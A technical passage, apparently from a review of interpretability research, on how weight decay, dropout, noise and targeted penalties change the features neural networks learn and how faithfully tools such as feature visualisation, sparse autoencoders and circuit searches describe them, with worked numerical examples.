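With a single output number there is only one singular direction, and it may combine what a person would call separate features. If object shape has a covariance of 0.6 with the label and background colour 0.7, and the two are uncorrelated with unit variance, the direction mixes them in the ratio 6 to 7. Weight decay shrinks the whole mixture without changing that ratio, so an experimenter can't count on it to leave a binary classifier with one recognisable feature.

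When inputs are correlated, a strong penalty can even make a network rely on something that an ordinary network ignores. Let $y=x_1$, and let $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own. Both have unit variance. Without a penalty, a one-layer network gives them weights of 1 and 0. With weight decay the weights are

$$w=(A+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xy]$$

where $A$ is the matrix of input covariances and $\mathbb{E}[xy]=(1,\,0.8)$. At $\lambda=1$ this gives 0.40 and 0.24, and at $\lambda=10$ it gives 0.086 and 0.066. As $\lambda$ grows, the ratio of the two weights approaches 0.8, because $\lambda I$ swamps the matrix $A$ that would have separated the real cause from its correlate. The solution that Ziyin and colleagues derive for two layers contains the same kind of inverse, so a two-layer network close to collapse also weights its inputs by their raw covariance with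 the label. The irrelevant input $x_2$ then has almost as much influence as the one that determines the answer.

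## Experiments with weight decay, dropout and noise

Engineers usually try several penalty strengths and keep the one with the best accuracy on new data, so most published comparisons of regularisers involve normally regularised networks. These comparisons still show how adding a penalty changes features, and a few include a network that was overregularised or close to it.

### Counting units that match human concepts

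In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many of a network's units match concepts that people have words for. They assembled Broden, an image collection in which annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials, and labelled whole images with textures and scenes. Each pixel also has one of eleven colour names. They tested each unit $k$ in four steps.

1. Run every image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
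2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and mark the area $M_k(x)$ where it reaches the threshold.
4. Compare this area with the area $L_c(x)$ that carries the label $c$.

The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their union, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

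If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 2,000 and 200 pixels are in both, the union has 2,800 pixels and the score is 200/2,800, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts that its units detect. To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that activated each unit most. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the descriptions written by other people.

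The comparison of training methods used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The standard version has dropout in the fully connected layers. One variant had no dropout, another added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer, and three more repeated the standard training from new random weights.

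The three repeats reached about 50.0% accuracy on validation images and had similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, accuracy was 49.2%, and the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Since dropout raised accuracy, the standard network was not overregularised. The dropout was in later layers than the detectors, so a regulariser can change features in layers it doesn't act on directly.

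Batch normalisation gave the highest accuracy, 50.5%, but far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the activations rotate more easily during training, which spreads each concept over many units. They had already rotated the activations of a trained AlexNet by replacing the 256 units of its last convolutional layer with random orthogonal combinations of them. This reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, although undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged.

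A fall in unique detectors under a strong penalty doesn't prove that the network has lost features. Weight decay doesn't favour one feature per unit in a linear network, because rotating a hidden layer leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. This argument doesn't apply to an L1 penalty, because rotation changes the sum of absolute weights.

The detector count is useful for comparing penalty strengths because it depends only on how a unit ranks positions. If weight decay shrinks all activations by the same factor, the threshold shrinks with them and the score stays the same. However, dead units inflate the count. A dead unit has the same activation everywhere, so its threshold equals that constant and step 3 marks every pixel. Its score for a colour is then the share of pixels with that colour. Eleven colour names cover every pixel, so the most common one has a share of at least 1/11,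 or about 0.09, and the dead unit counts as a colour detector. In an overregularised network with many dead units, an experimenter would have to remove them before counting.

### Dropout from ordinary to extreme

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) looked at features that can be seen without a visualisation tool. They trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each autoencoder had one hidden layer of 256 rectified units. A first-layer unit computes $w\cdot x$ plus a bias, so among all images of a given length, the one proportional to $w$ activates it most. A picture of the weights is therefore the correct result for feature visualisation without an image prior.

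Srivastava and colleagues trained one autoencoder on digits without dropout and another with half its hidden units dropped at each training step. Pictures of individual hidden units showed nothing recognisable in the first autoencoder, but showed edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image in the second. Both autoencoders reconstructed new digits about equally well, so neither was overregularised. The researchers attribute the difference to co-adaptation, in which a unit trained without dropout can specialise in correcting the errors of particular other units and then means little on its own. With dropout, the average activation also fell from about 2.0 to 0.7, and few units were strongly active at once.

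The researchers repeated the comparison with restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn how likely different inputs are. This time the version without dropout had sharp, stroke-like features and the dropout version had coarser ones, whereas in the earlier architecture dropout had produced the strokes. The researchers judged the features by eye in both experiments.

The same paper includes an overregularised network. Srivastava and colleagues trained a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 2,048 units and varied the share of units that dropout removed. Test error hardly changed when that share was between 20% and 60%. At much higher shares, training and test error both rose, and at 90% the test error was 2.7%.

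They then adjusted the width of the layers so that the average number of active units stayed at 256 in the first two hidden layers and 512 in the third. At 90% dropout, the layers had 2,560, 2,560 and 5,120 units, and test error fell to 1.7%. Much of the damage came from having too few units active at once. Strong dropout can cause underfitting both by overregularising the network and by making it too small, so it is less suitable than weight decay for a controlled test. The paper shows features only for 50% dropout, so we can't tell what the overregularised classifier had learned.

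### Reading features from the weights of bilinear networks

With weight decay and noise, the change in features is easiest to see in bilinear networks, whose features follow from the weights by exact algebra. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them element by element, $g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx)$. If a linear output layer follows, the score for any one digit has the form

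$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. The eigenvectors $v_i$ are perpendicular patterns of length one. The eigenvalue $\mu_i$ gives the amount by which a match with pattern $v_i$ raises or lowers the score. Because of the square, an image and its negative give the same result.

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) trained such networks on MNIST with 300 units per layer. They used weight decay of 0.5 with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. They also tried adding random noise, which they call latent noise, to the input of every layer, with a standard deviation 0.33 times that of the input. The networks had no biases or normalisation layers, so training could not cancel the penalty by rescaling. Keeping only the ten largest eigenvalues for each digit reduced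 accuracy by less than 1%.

| Regularisation | Accuracy on new digits | Largest patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.05% | noisy, with large values near the image border |
| Latent noise | 98.34% | less noisy, with no large border values |
| Weight decay | lower than with none | less fine-grained noise |
| Both | same as with none | cleanest |

Among the networks here with published pictures of their features, the one with weight decay alone is one of the closest to being overregularised. At the initial learning rate of 0.001, the penalty multiplies every weight by 0.9995 at each step, so a weight that the data did not affect would lose 26% of its size in one pass through the 60,000 training digits. But Pearce and colleagues don't report training accuracy, so it is unclear whether the network meets the definition of overregularised.

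Input noise acts like weight decay in a linear network, but the two changed the pictures differently, possibly because of AdamW. Adam rescales the gradient caused by the noise, which enlarges updates most for weights with small gradients, but it does not rescale AdamW's own weight decay. Pixels near the border are rarely bright, so their weights tend to have small gradients, and the noise should shrink them most. Pearce and colleagues did not test this explanation.

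Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with different amounts of noise added to the images in a follow-up paper, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. Without noise, the largest patterns focused on a few outlying pixels. More noise made them look more like digits and left fewer important eigenvalues. The average digit in their data has a length of about 0.3, and noise of length 1 distorts it heavily but leaves it recognisable. Across repeated training runs, the largest patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical, so the features were fairly stable. The judgement that they look like digits is again visual.

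These networks would make a good test for feature visualisation because the experimenter would know the correct result in advance. A one-layer bilinear network computes a score $x^\top Ax$ from the pixels $x$, where $A$ is a single symmetric matrix, so the gradient is $2Ax$. If the tool uses gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ and rescales the picture to length one after each step, each step multiplies the part of the picture along an eigenvector of $A$ by $1+2\eta\mu_i$ before the rescaling, where $\mu_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. With small steps, the picture approaches the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue.

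Convergence to the leading pattern is faster when the gap between eigenvalues is larger. With $\eta=0.1$ and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.9, the leading pattern grows only about 5 times as much as the next one in 100 steps. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2, it grows more than a million times as much. If regularisation widens the gap, the same tool will produce a cleaner picture from the regularised network. That cleaner picture wouldn't show that the tool also works when several features are about equally strong.

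### Sparse activations and lower accuracy

Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared several regularisers on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10. Their network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they trained it for 30 passes through the data. They measured how many filters respond at each position of a layer. Their measure turns the activations $a_l$ of the layer's $D$ filters into shares $p_l$ that sum to one, and then computes the sparsity $s$:

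$$p_l=\frac{e^{a_l}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}},\qquad s=1-\frac{1}{D}\exp\Big(-\sum_l p_l\ln p_l\Big)$$

The exponential on the right is an effective number of active filters. It equals $D$ when all filters respond equally and 1 when a single filter dominates, so $s$ runs from 0 to just under 1.

| Regulariser | Best test accuracy | Sparsity during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | jumps in most layers as overfitting begins |
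| Dropout (30% to 50%) | 40.3% | close to 1 after 18 passes, except in the first layer |
| L1 penalty | 32.7% | quickly close to 1 in every layer |
| Weight decay | 28.7% | starts to rise slowly before clear overfitting |
| Batch normalisation | 49.5% | settles below 1 in most layers |

Both weight penalties gave lower test accuracy than no penalty, which is consistent with overregularisation. But Huesmann and colleagues report neither the penalty strengths nor the training accuracies. The test loss of both networks began to rise within 20 passes, which they interpret as overfitting. An overregularised network should have little capacity left to overfit, so these two may have had some other problem. The fixed learning rate and short training could have contributed.

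The sparsity measure also depends on the scale of the activations, which makes it unsuitable for comparing penalty strengths. In a layer with 512 filters where one has an activation of 10 and the others 0, the sparsity is 0.997. If weight decay divides all the activations by ten, the sparsity falls to 0.002, even though the same filter is still the only one responding. The result for the L1 penalty is more informative, because sparsity rose even though the penalty pushes the weights towards zero. This agrees with the expectation that an L1 penalty concentrates the response in a few filters.

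### Units that a network can do without

A strong penalty should leave a network with fewer features than units. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) measured two kinds of superfluous unit. Prunable units can be removed without much effect on the output. To estimate their number, the team removed random units until the network changed its label for a fifth of the test images. Redundant units have activations that are combinations of other units' activations. To count them, the team calculated how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations, and subtracted that from the number of units in the layer.

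The experiments used small AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10 at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. Some had no regulariser, and others had dropout, weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or all three. In every case, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable and redundant units. The regularisers had only modest effects on this trend, but the random starting weights shifted the balance between the two kinds of unit. The paper does not give the strengths of dropout and weight decay for these networks, and nothing indicates that any was overregularised.

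The redundancy measure is still useful for a test. If all the hidden units represent the same feature, as in the two-layer theory with noise, the activations vary along a single direction and the method finds one feature. Counting inactive units would miss this simplification because every unit is active.

Casper and colleagues also used feature visualisation, but to compare widths rather than regularisers. They made pictures for eight units in each of 16 parts of two larger image networks, using a narrow and a wide version of each network. They used the difference between neighbouring pixels as a stand-in for interpretability. Pictures from the narrow versions were clearly smoother in five parts, clearly rougher in two and not clearly different in the other nine. Having fewer units therefore did not reliably produce smoother pictures.

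### Memorised examples as the opposite extreme

An overregularised network has too few features for its task, while one that memorises can have a separate feature for each training example. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied memorisation in a tiny artificial model. Each input $x$ lists the values of 10,000 features, and each value has a 99.9% probability of being zero. The model compresses $x$ into two numbers, $h=Wx$, and tries to reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

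With few training examples, their points $h$ formed a regular polygon, so each example had its own direction. The columns of $W$, which show where each feature goes, looked randomly scattered. With about 5,000 examples or more, the model represented five features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, the structure was messy and the loss on new data rose before it fell.

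Most of the models used weight decay of 0.01. This penalty was mild, because at the paper's learning rates a weight that the data did not affect would keep about 78% of its size by the end of training. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, repeated the experiment at several strengths. At each strength, the model switched from memorisation to general features when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, though the pattern was less clear in models with more hidden dimensions. If weight decay limits memorisation, a stronger penalty should have made the switch happen with fewer examples.

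In this model, the amount of data, not the penalty, determined what kind of features the network learned. An experimenter who trains an overregularised network on a small dataset therefore can't assume that the penalty has removed features that represent single training examples. If a visualisation of such a network shows a jumble of training images, it may be an accurate picture of what the network learned.

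### How the results compare with the theory

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), stronger weight decay reduced the rank of the weight matrices (the number of independent directions they use). Networks with very strong weight decay still worked on new data, although their rank was much lower. Too much weight decay shrank the weights to nothing. The linear theory predicts the same sequence, and results from Najaf and Ongie's image-fitting networks are consistent with it.

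The directions in the weights match linear theory less well. In the best solution for a linear network, neighbouring layers have matching singular vectors, so each feature passes from one layer to the next without mixing with the others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports close alignment of the largest singular vectors only in the most strongly penalised Transformer.

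*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes a similar dependence on regularisation strength. Its fully connected networks predicted numbers and were trained with weight decay of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 or 0.001. At 0.001, but not at the lower values, the weights lined up with the directions in which the activations varied. Reading features straight from the weights is therefore risky in a network with weak weight decay, because the weights may contain directions in which the activations never vary. The paper treats 0.001 as the right setting, so this result concerns normal regularisation.

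Over a weaker range, weight decay seems to affect mainly the speed of training. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) varied it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 in a rectified network trained on MNIST and studied neural collapse, in which the activations for all examples of a class converge to a single point late in training, although the network still depends on its input. Weight decay changed how fast this happened but not the average size of the activations when it did, which stayed at about 1.03. Replacing the rectified units with a smooth type raised that average to 3.26. An experimenter who compares only weak penalties may see no loss of features.

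Theory also predicts that a penalty will harm some classes more than others. When a two-layer network loses its weakest feature, it gets worse at any class that depends on that feature and barely changes on the others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found a related effect of data augmentation in 2022, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023). Cropping images and changing their colours during training can make a network do well on some classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and badly on others. Average accuracy can hide such losses, so a sweep of penalty strengths should record accuracy for each class.

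The dropout autoencoder's units responded to strokes in different places. This is compatible with the theory that hidden-unit noise should make all units respond to the same direction, because that result is for linear networks with a single output and weight decay. An autoencoder has as many outputs as pixels and needs many directions to reproduce them.

Results on misleading features are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the watermark example, weight decay leaves a network relying on the watermark alone. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that, for most of the training methods it compared, independence from misleading features closely followed the strength of weight decay. However, these methods also train the network to ignore image regions that people have marked as irrelevant. This discourages the network from using the misleading feature, and weight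 decay may then remove what is left of it. With weight decay alone, the watermark could still be the last feature left.

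## Experiments with penalties on one chosen property

Weight decay and dropout simplify a network as a whole, so an experimenter can't be sure beforehand which features will change. Other penalties act on a single property that an interpretability tool depends on. For example, if a penalty makes each unit respond to more classes, visualisations of single units should change in a predictable direction.

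These penalties often make explanations clearer, meaning easier for a person to read, for example by producing a recognisable picture or a diagram with few parts. But the explanations may be no more faithful, meaning that they may not match what the network does any better when someone changes its input or its parts. The static that a classifier labels as a bell pepper is unclear, but it is faithful because the network gives it a high score. A strong image prior would produce natural-looking photographs from a collapsed network, which would be easy to read but would misrepresent what the network does.

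### Class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image. They averaged the unit's activation over all positions in an image and then over all images of a class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the unit's favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ the average for all the others, the selectivity index is

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}+\epsilon}$$

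where $\epsilon=10^{-7}$ prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and about 1 for a unit that responds to one class only. Multiplying all activations by the same number barely changes it, so training can't satisfy the penalty just by shrinking the weights. But a dead unit also has an index of 0, so an experimenter should count dead units separately.

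Training minimises $L-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$, where $\overline{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each hidden layer and then over the layers. Selectivity is lowered when $\alpha$ is negative and raised when it is positive. Leavitt and Morcos tried values from −100 to 100, with 20 training runs per setting. They trained image classifiers on two datasets, using ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet50 for Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 for CIFAR-10.

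| Network | Selectivity divided by | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 3 | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20 | −2 points |
| VGG16-like | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | 10 | about −1 point |

Reducing selectivity further hurt accuracy, which in ResNet18 fell steadily as $\alpha$ dropped below $-3.5$. Raising selectivity was much more damaging. Accuracy dropped even at the smallest positive value tested, 0.1, and at $\alpha=5$ ResNet18 reached only about 25%, half its normal accuracy.

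Training might satisfy the penalty by spreading class selectivity over combinations of units instead of removing it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. Some class information near the output may therefore have moved from single units into combinations, where pictures of single units would not show it.

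ResNet18 at $\alpha=-1$ is more accurate than the ordinary version although its units are less selective. If its units produced vaguer pictures, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network had learned less about the classes. At $\alpha=5$ the pictures would probably be easier to name, but the network makes far more mistakes. Leavitt and Morcos warn against treating the properties of single units as representative of how a network works.

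The selectivity penalty is only a loose test of feature visualisation, because the class selectivity index is calculated from average activations, while feature visualisation maximises activation. A unit with the same average activation for every class may still respond most strongly to one photograph of a dog. A detector for vertical edges also has low class selectivity, since edges occur in every class, but its visualisation can be clear.

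### Units that respond to one feature

A better target than class preference is whether a unit responds to a single feature. Researchers call such units monosemantic, and call units that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied small networks whose features they knew exactly. Each example contained about 8 of 512 possible features. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 rectified units had to recover the original values. For a unit with activation $h(F_j)$ when only feature $j$ is present, the score is

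$$r=\frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\sum_j h(F_j)}$$

leaving out a tiny constant in the denominator. A unit counts as monosemantic if $r$ is above 0.999.

Networks with the same loss had very different numbers of monosemantic units, depending on the learning rate. The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, which probably block weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1. At that value no unit responds to anything, so the gradient is zero and training can't begin. To get around this, they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved them towards zero until units started to respond. They switched the weight decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks had roughly one monosemantic unit per feature and about the same loss as before.

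The negative starting bias produced the monosemantic units, but a stronger penalty made the biases decay faster. When the decay was too fast, the biases returned to near zero before the network had learned its features, and more units ended up polysemantic and therefore harder to interpret.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on the activations. It could produce similar numbers of monosemantic units, but too strong a penalty hurt performance and too weak a one left more units polysemantic. The negative bias slightly raised the loss of networks with 256 to 512 units, which had no more units than features, and lowered the loss of networks with more than 512.

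Feature visualisation can miss the effect of the bias on whether a unit is polysemantic. Suppose a first-layer unit has a weight vector $w$ of length one that points along the code for feature 1, and the code for feature 2 overlaps with $w$ by 0.2. With a bias of 0, the two features produce activations of 1 and 0.2, so $r\approx0.83$ if no other features activate the unit. With a bias of −0.3, the activations are 0.7 and 0, so $r=1$. In both cases, among inputs of a given length, the one pointing along $w$ activates the unit most, so a correct visualisation is the same for the polysemantic unit and the monosemantic one. If the bias is strongly negative, the optimisation may not start, because random noise leaves the unit inactive and the gradient at zero.

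### Units pushed away from the data

In *From Latent Space to Training Data*, Alba and López-Rubio (2026) tested penalties meant to give each hidden unit its own role. Their networks used $N$ hidden units with activation $e^{-(wx+b)^2}$ to fit $N$ random points with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Each unit responds most strongly at its centre, $x=-b/w$, so the correct feature visualisation is a single number. They reconstructed the training points from these centres and measured the error.

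The experiments compared three penalties, each at a strength of 0.01. The coverage penalty favours having a centre near every training input, the separation penalty keeps the centres apart, and the overlap penalty discourages two units from responding to the same input. The coverage penalty alone reduced the reconstruction error by 1% to 13%, depending on $N$. The separation penalty had mixed effects. The overlap penalty alone increased the error, because units whose centres are far from all the data respond to none of it, so moving centres away from the data lowers the penalty. At $N=100$, it pushed every centre outside the range of the training inputs and increased the error by about 48%.

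The correct visualisation of such a unit is an input unlike any training example. An image prior that favours natural inputs would hide this and make the unit appear to respond to something in the training data.

Alba and López-Rubio argue that the overlap penalty did not interfere with fitting, because the data loss with and without it differed by less than 10%. But for 30 or more points, the average losses all lay between 0.084 and 0.091. Always answering 0.5 would have given a loss of about 0.083, the variance of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. These networks had learned almost nothing about the points, so we can't tell from this experiment how the penalty affects a network that fits its data. The argument about how centres escape does not depend on the fit, though.

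### A penalty on the tool

Experimenters can also leave the network unchanged and penalise the weights of the tool that explains it. A sparse autoencoder retrained from a different random start often splits the network's activations into different parts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a squared penalty on the autoencoder's weights. They applied the penalty to autoencoders with 16,384 parts, trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

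About 90% of the parts collapsed to zero. Among those that survived, the share that reappeared in training runs from different random starts rose from under 2% to about 35%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer parts, and that an unpenalised autoencoder of the right size might do as well, but they did not make that comparison.

They also tested whether descriptions of the parts matched the parts' effects on generated text. One language model wrote a description of each part, and a score measured how well a second model could use it to predict when the part was active. The researchers then added the part's direction to Pythia's activations while it generated text, and another language model judged whether the text had moved towards the description. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, while the average description score stayed about the same.

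The gain looks smaller when parts with no usable description count as failures. All 300 sampled parts had a usable description without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. Including the other 115 makes the penalised success rate 72 out of 900, or 8.0%.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. The method limits the number of nonzero weights directly, so it needs no $\lambda$ to balance a penalty against the data loss, but too strict a limit also lowers performance.

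The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and connections that can perform the task when every other unit is held at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability.

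One circuit passed a test that did not depend on its readability. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in these models, far more than in ordinary models. Removing weights after training seems to help less. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned pretrained image transformers. The pruned models' circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections, but their units were not consistently more selective, nor their attribution maps more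 faithful. The difference may arise because a network trained with a limit on nonzero weights can learn features that suit that limit.

### Sensitivity to the input

An experimenter can directly penalise the input gradient, which the simplest attribution maps display:

$$L+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$$

In a linear network with one output, the gradient is the weight vector, so this penalty is the same as weight decay. Adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to its input. At each step, it changes the training image slightly in the way that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image.

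Gradient maps from such networks often outline the object in the photograph, while those from ordinary networks look like noise. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with first observing this. Following these gradients step by step to raise a class output can also generate rough images of the class, which is feature visualisation of an output unit.

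Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using several methods, including the gradient penalty, random noise and adversarial training, each at increasing strengths. To rate the classifier's gradient maps without human judges, they used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the maps with the output of a diffusion model, a type of image generator. For each photograph, the diffusion model estimates which change to the pixels would make the image more probable.

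For each method, the similarity peaked at a medium strength, and accuracy dropped steeply at the strong end. Adversarial training on small ImageNet pictures gave the same pattern. Srinivas and colleagues call the strong end "excessive robustness", and it is the closest to overregularisation of the experiments with targeted penalties. Their theory predicts that training loss also rises there, which would match the definition of an overregularised network.

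Their explanation splits the gradient into two parts. One part points along changes that lead from one natural image to another, and the other, $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$, points along changes that make the image unnatural. For small random noise $u$, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla_x f\cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the unnatural part of the noise, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\approx\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2}$$

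If a network hardly reacts to unnatural changes to an image, its gradient consists mostly of natural ones. The penalty shrinks the unnatural part of the gradient first. The training images are all natural, so shrinking that part barely reduces accuracy, whereas shrinking the natural part makes the network less able to tell real images apart.

This could also explain the decline when the penalty is strong. Suppose the squared lengths of the natural and unnatural parts are 9 and 1, so the unnatural part is 10% of the total. A moderate penalty might change them to 9 and 0.1, reducing the unnatural share to about 1%. A stronger one might leave 0.5 and 0.1, raising that share to about 17%.

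Too little training may also have contributed to the decline. For large gradient penalties, Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the penalty but kept the number of passes through the data at 200. They don't mention lowering the learning rate for random noise or adversarial training, where the same decline occurred, so too little training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

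A noisy map from an ordinary network is as faithful as a clear one from a robust network, because both correctly describe the effect of small changes to the pixels. The clearer maps came from changes to the network. An experimenter who expects the most strongly penalised network to have the cleanest map could therefore reject a tool that works.

Srinivas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew what the network should ignore. They placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary ResNet18 reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger after adversarial training. Because this test measures the network's behaviour directly, it is better evidence for a map that leaves out the letter than the map's appearance is.

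### Clear circuits that misrepresent the network

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on weight-sparse transformers with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched the complete models.

In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Training on stories should not teach a model this rule. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

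A search that keeps only some parts of a network can find behaviour that the complete network does not have. Suppose four parts contribute 4, −3, 2 and −2 to an output, for a total of 1. Keeping only the first part gives 4, and keeping only the second gives −3. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can reach many outputs that the complete network never produces.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun must match the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule always gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits were small and readable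 but almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched, whereas the complete model chose the correct one 81% of the time.

Drori attributes these failures to the search method rather than to sparse training. The search set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activations. Drori chose zero because it produced smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 units. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

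An explanation can be unfaithful even when it predicts the right outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines auxiliary networks that researchers use to trace circuits in language models. In a small logical model with known workings, these networks could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The replacement matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. To detect this error, an experimenter would have to change an intermediate step and check whether the explanation predicts the effect.

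## Checks of feature visualisation on ordinary networks

Like a circuit, a feature visualisation can be easy to read but misleading. Most checks of the method use ordinary image classifiers, where nobody has a complete account of what the network relies on. Researchers therefore compare visualisations with photographs, or ask people to predict a unit's behaviour from the visualisations.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that they could change a network's visualisations while keeping its behaviour on photographs almost the same. They then designed a check for networks that nobody has tampered with.

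### Path similarity

Path similarity measures how similar the activations caused by two inputs are at each layer of a network. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, using the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues. They chose output units because each should respond to a known class.

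1. Choose a class, make several visualisations of its output unit, and collect photographs of that class that the network labels correctly.
2. Run each picture through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, calculate the rank correlation between the activations for two pictures. Do this for photographs of the same class, for photographs of different classes, and for photographs paired with visualisations of their class.
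4. Average the correlations for each kind of pair and put the result for visualisations on a scale between the other two.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the activations. Suppose four units have activations of 9, 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph and 90, 30, 2 and 1 for a visualisation. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1, even though the visualisation activates the units much more strongly. If the visualisation gave 1, 2, 30 and 90, the correlation would be −1. Visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so a measure that depended on size would mostly reflect that difference.

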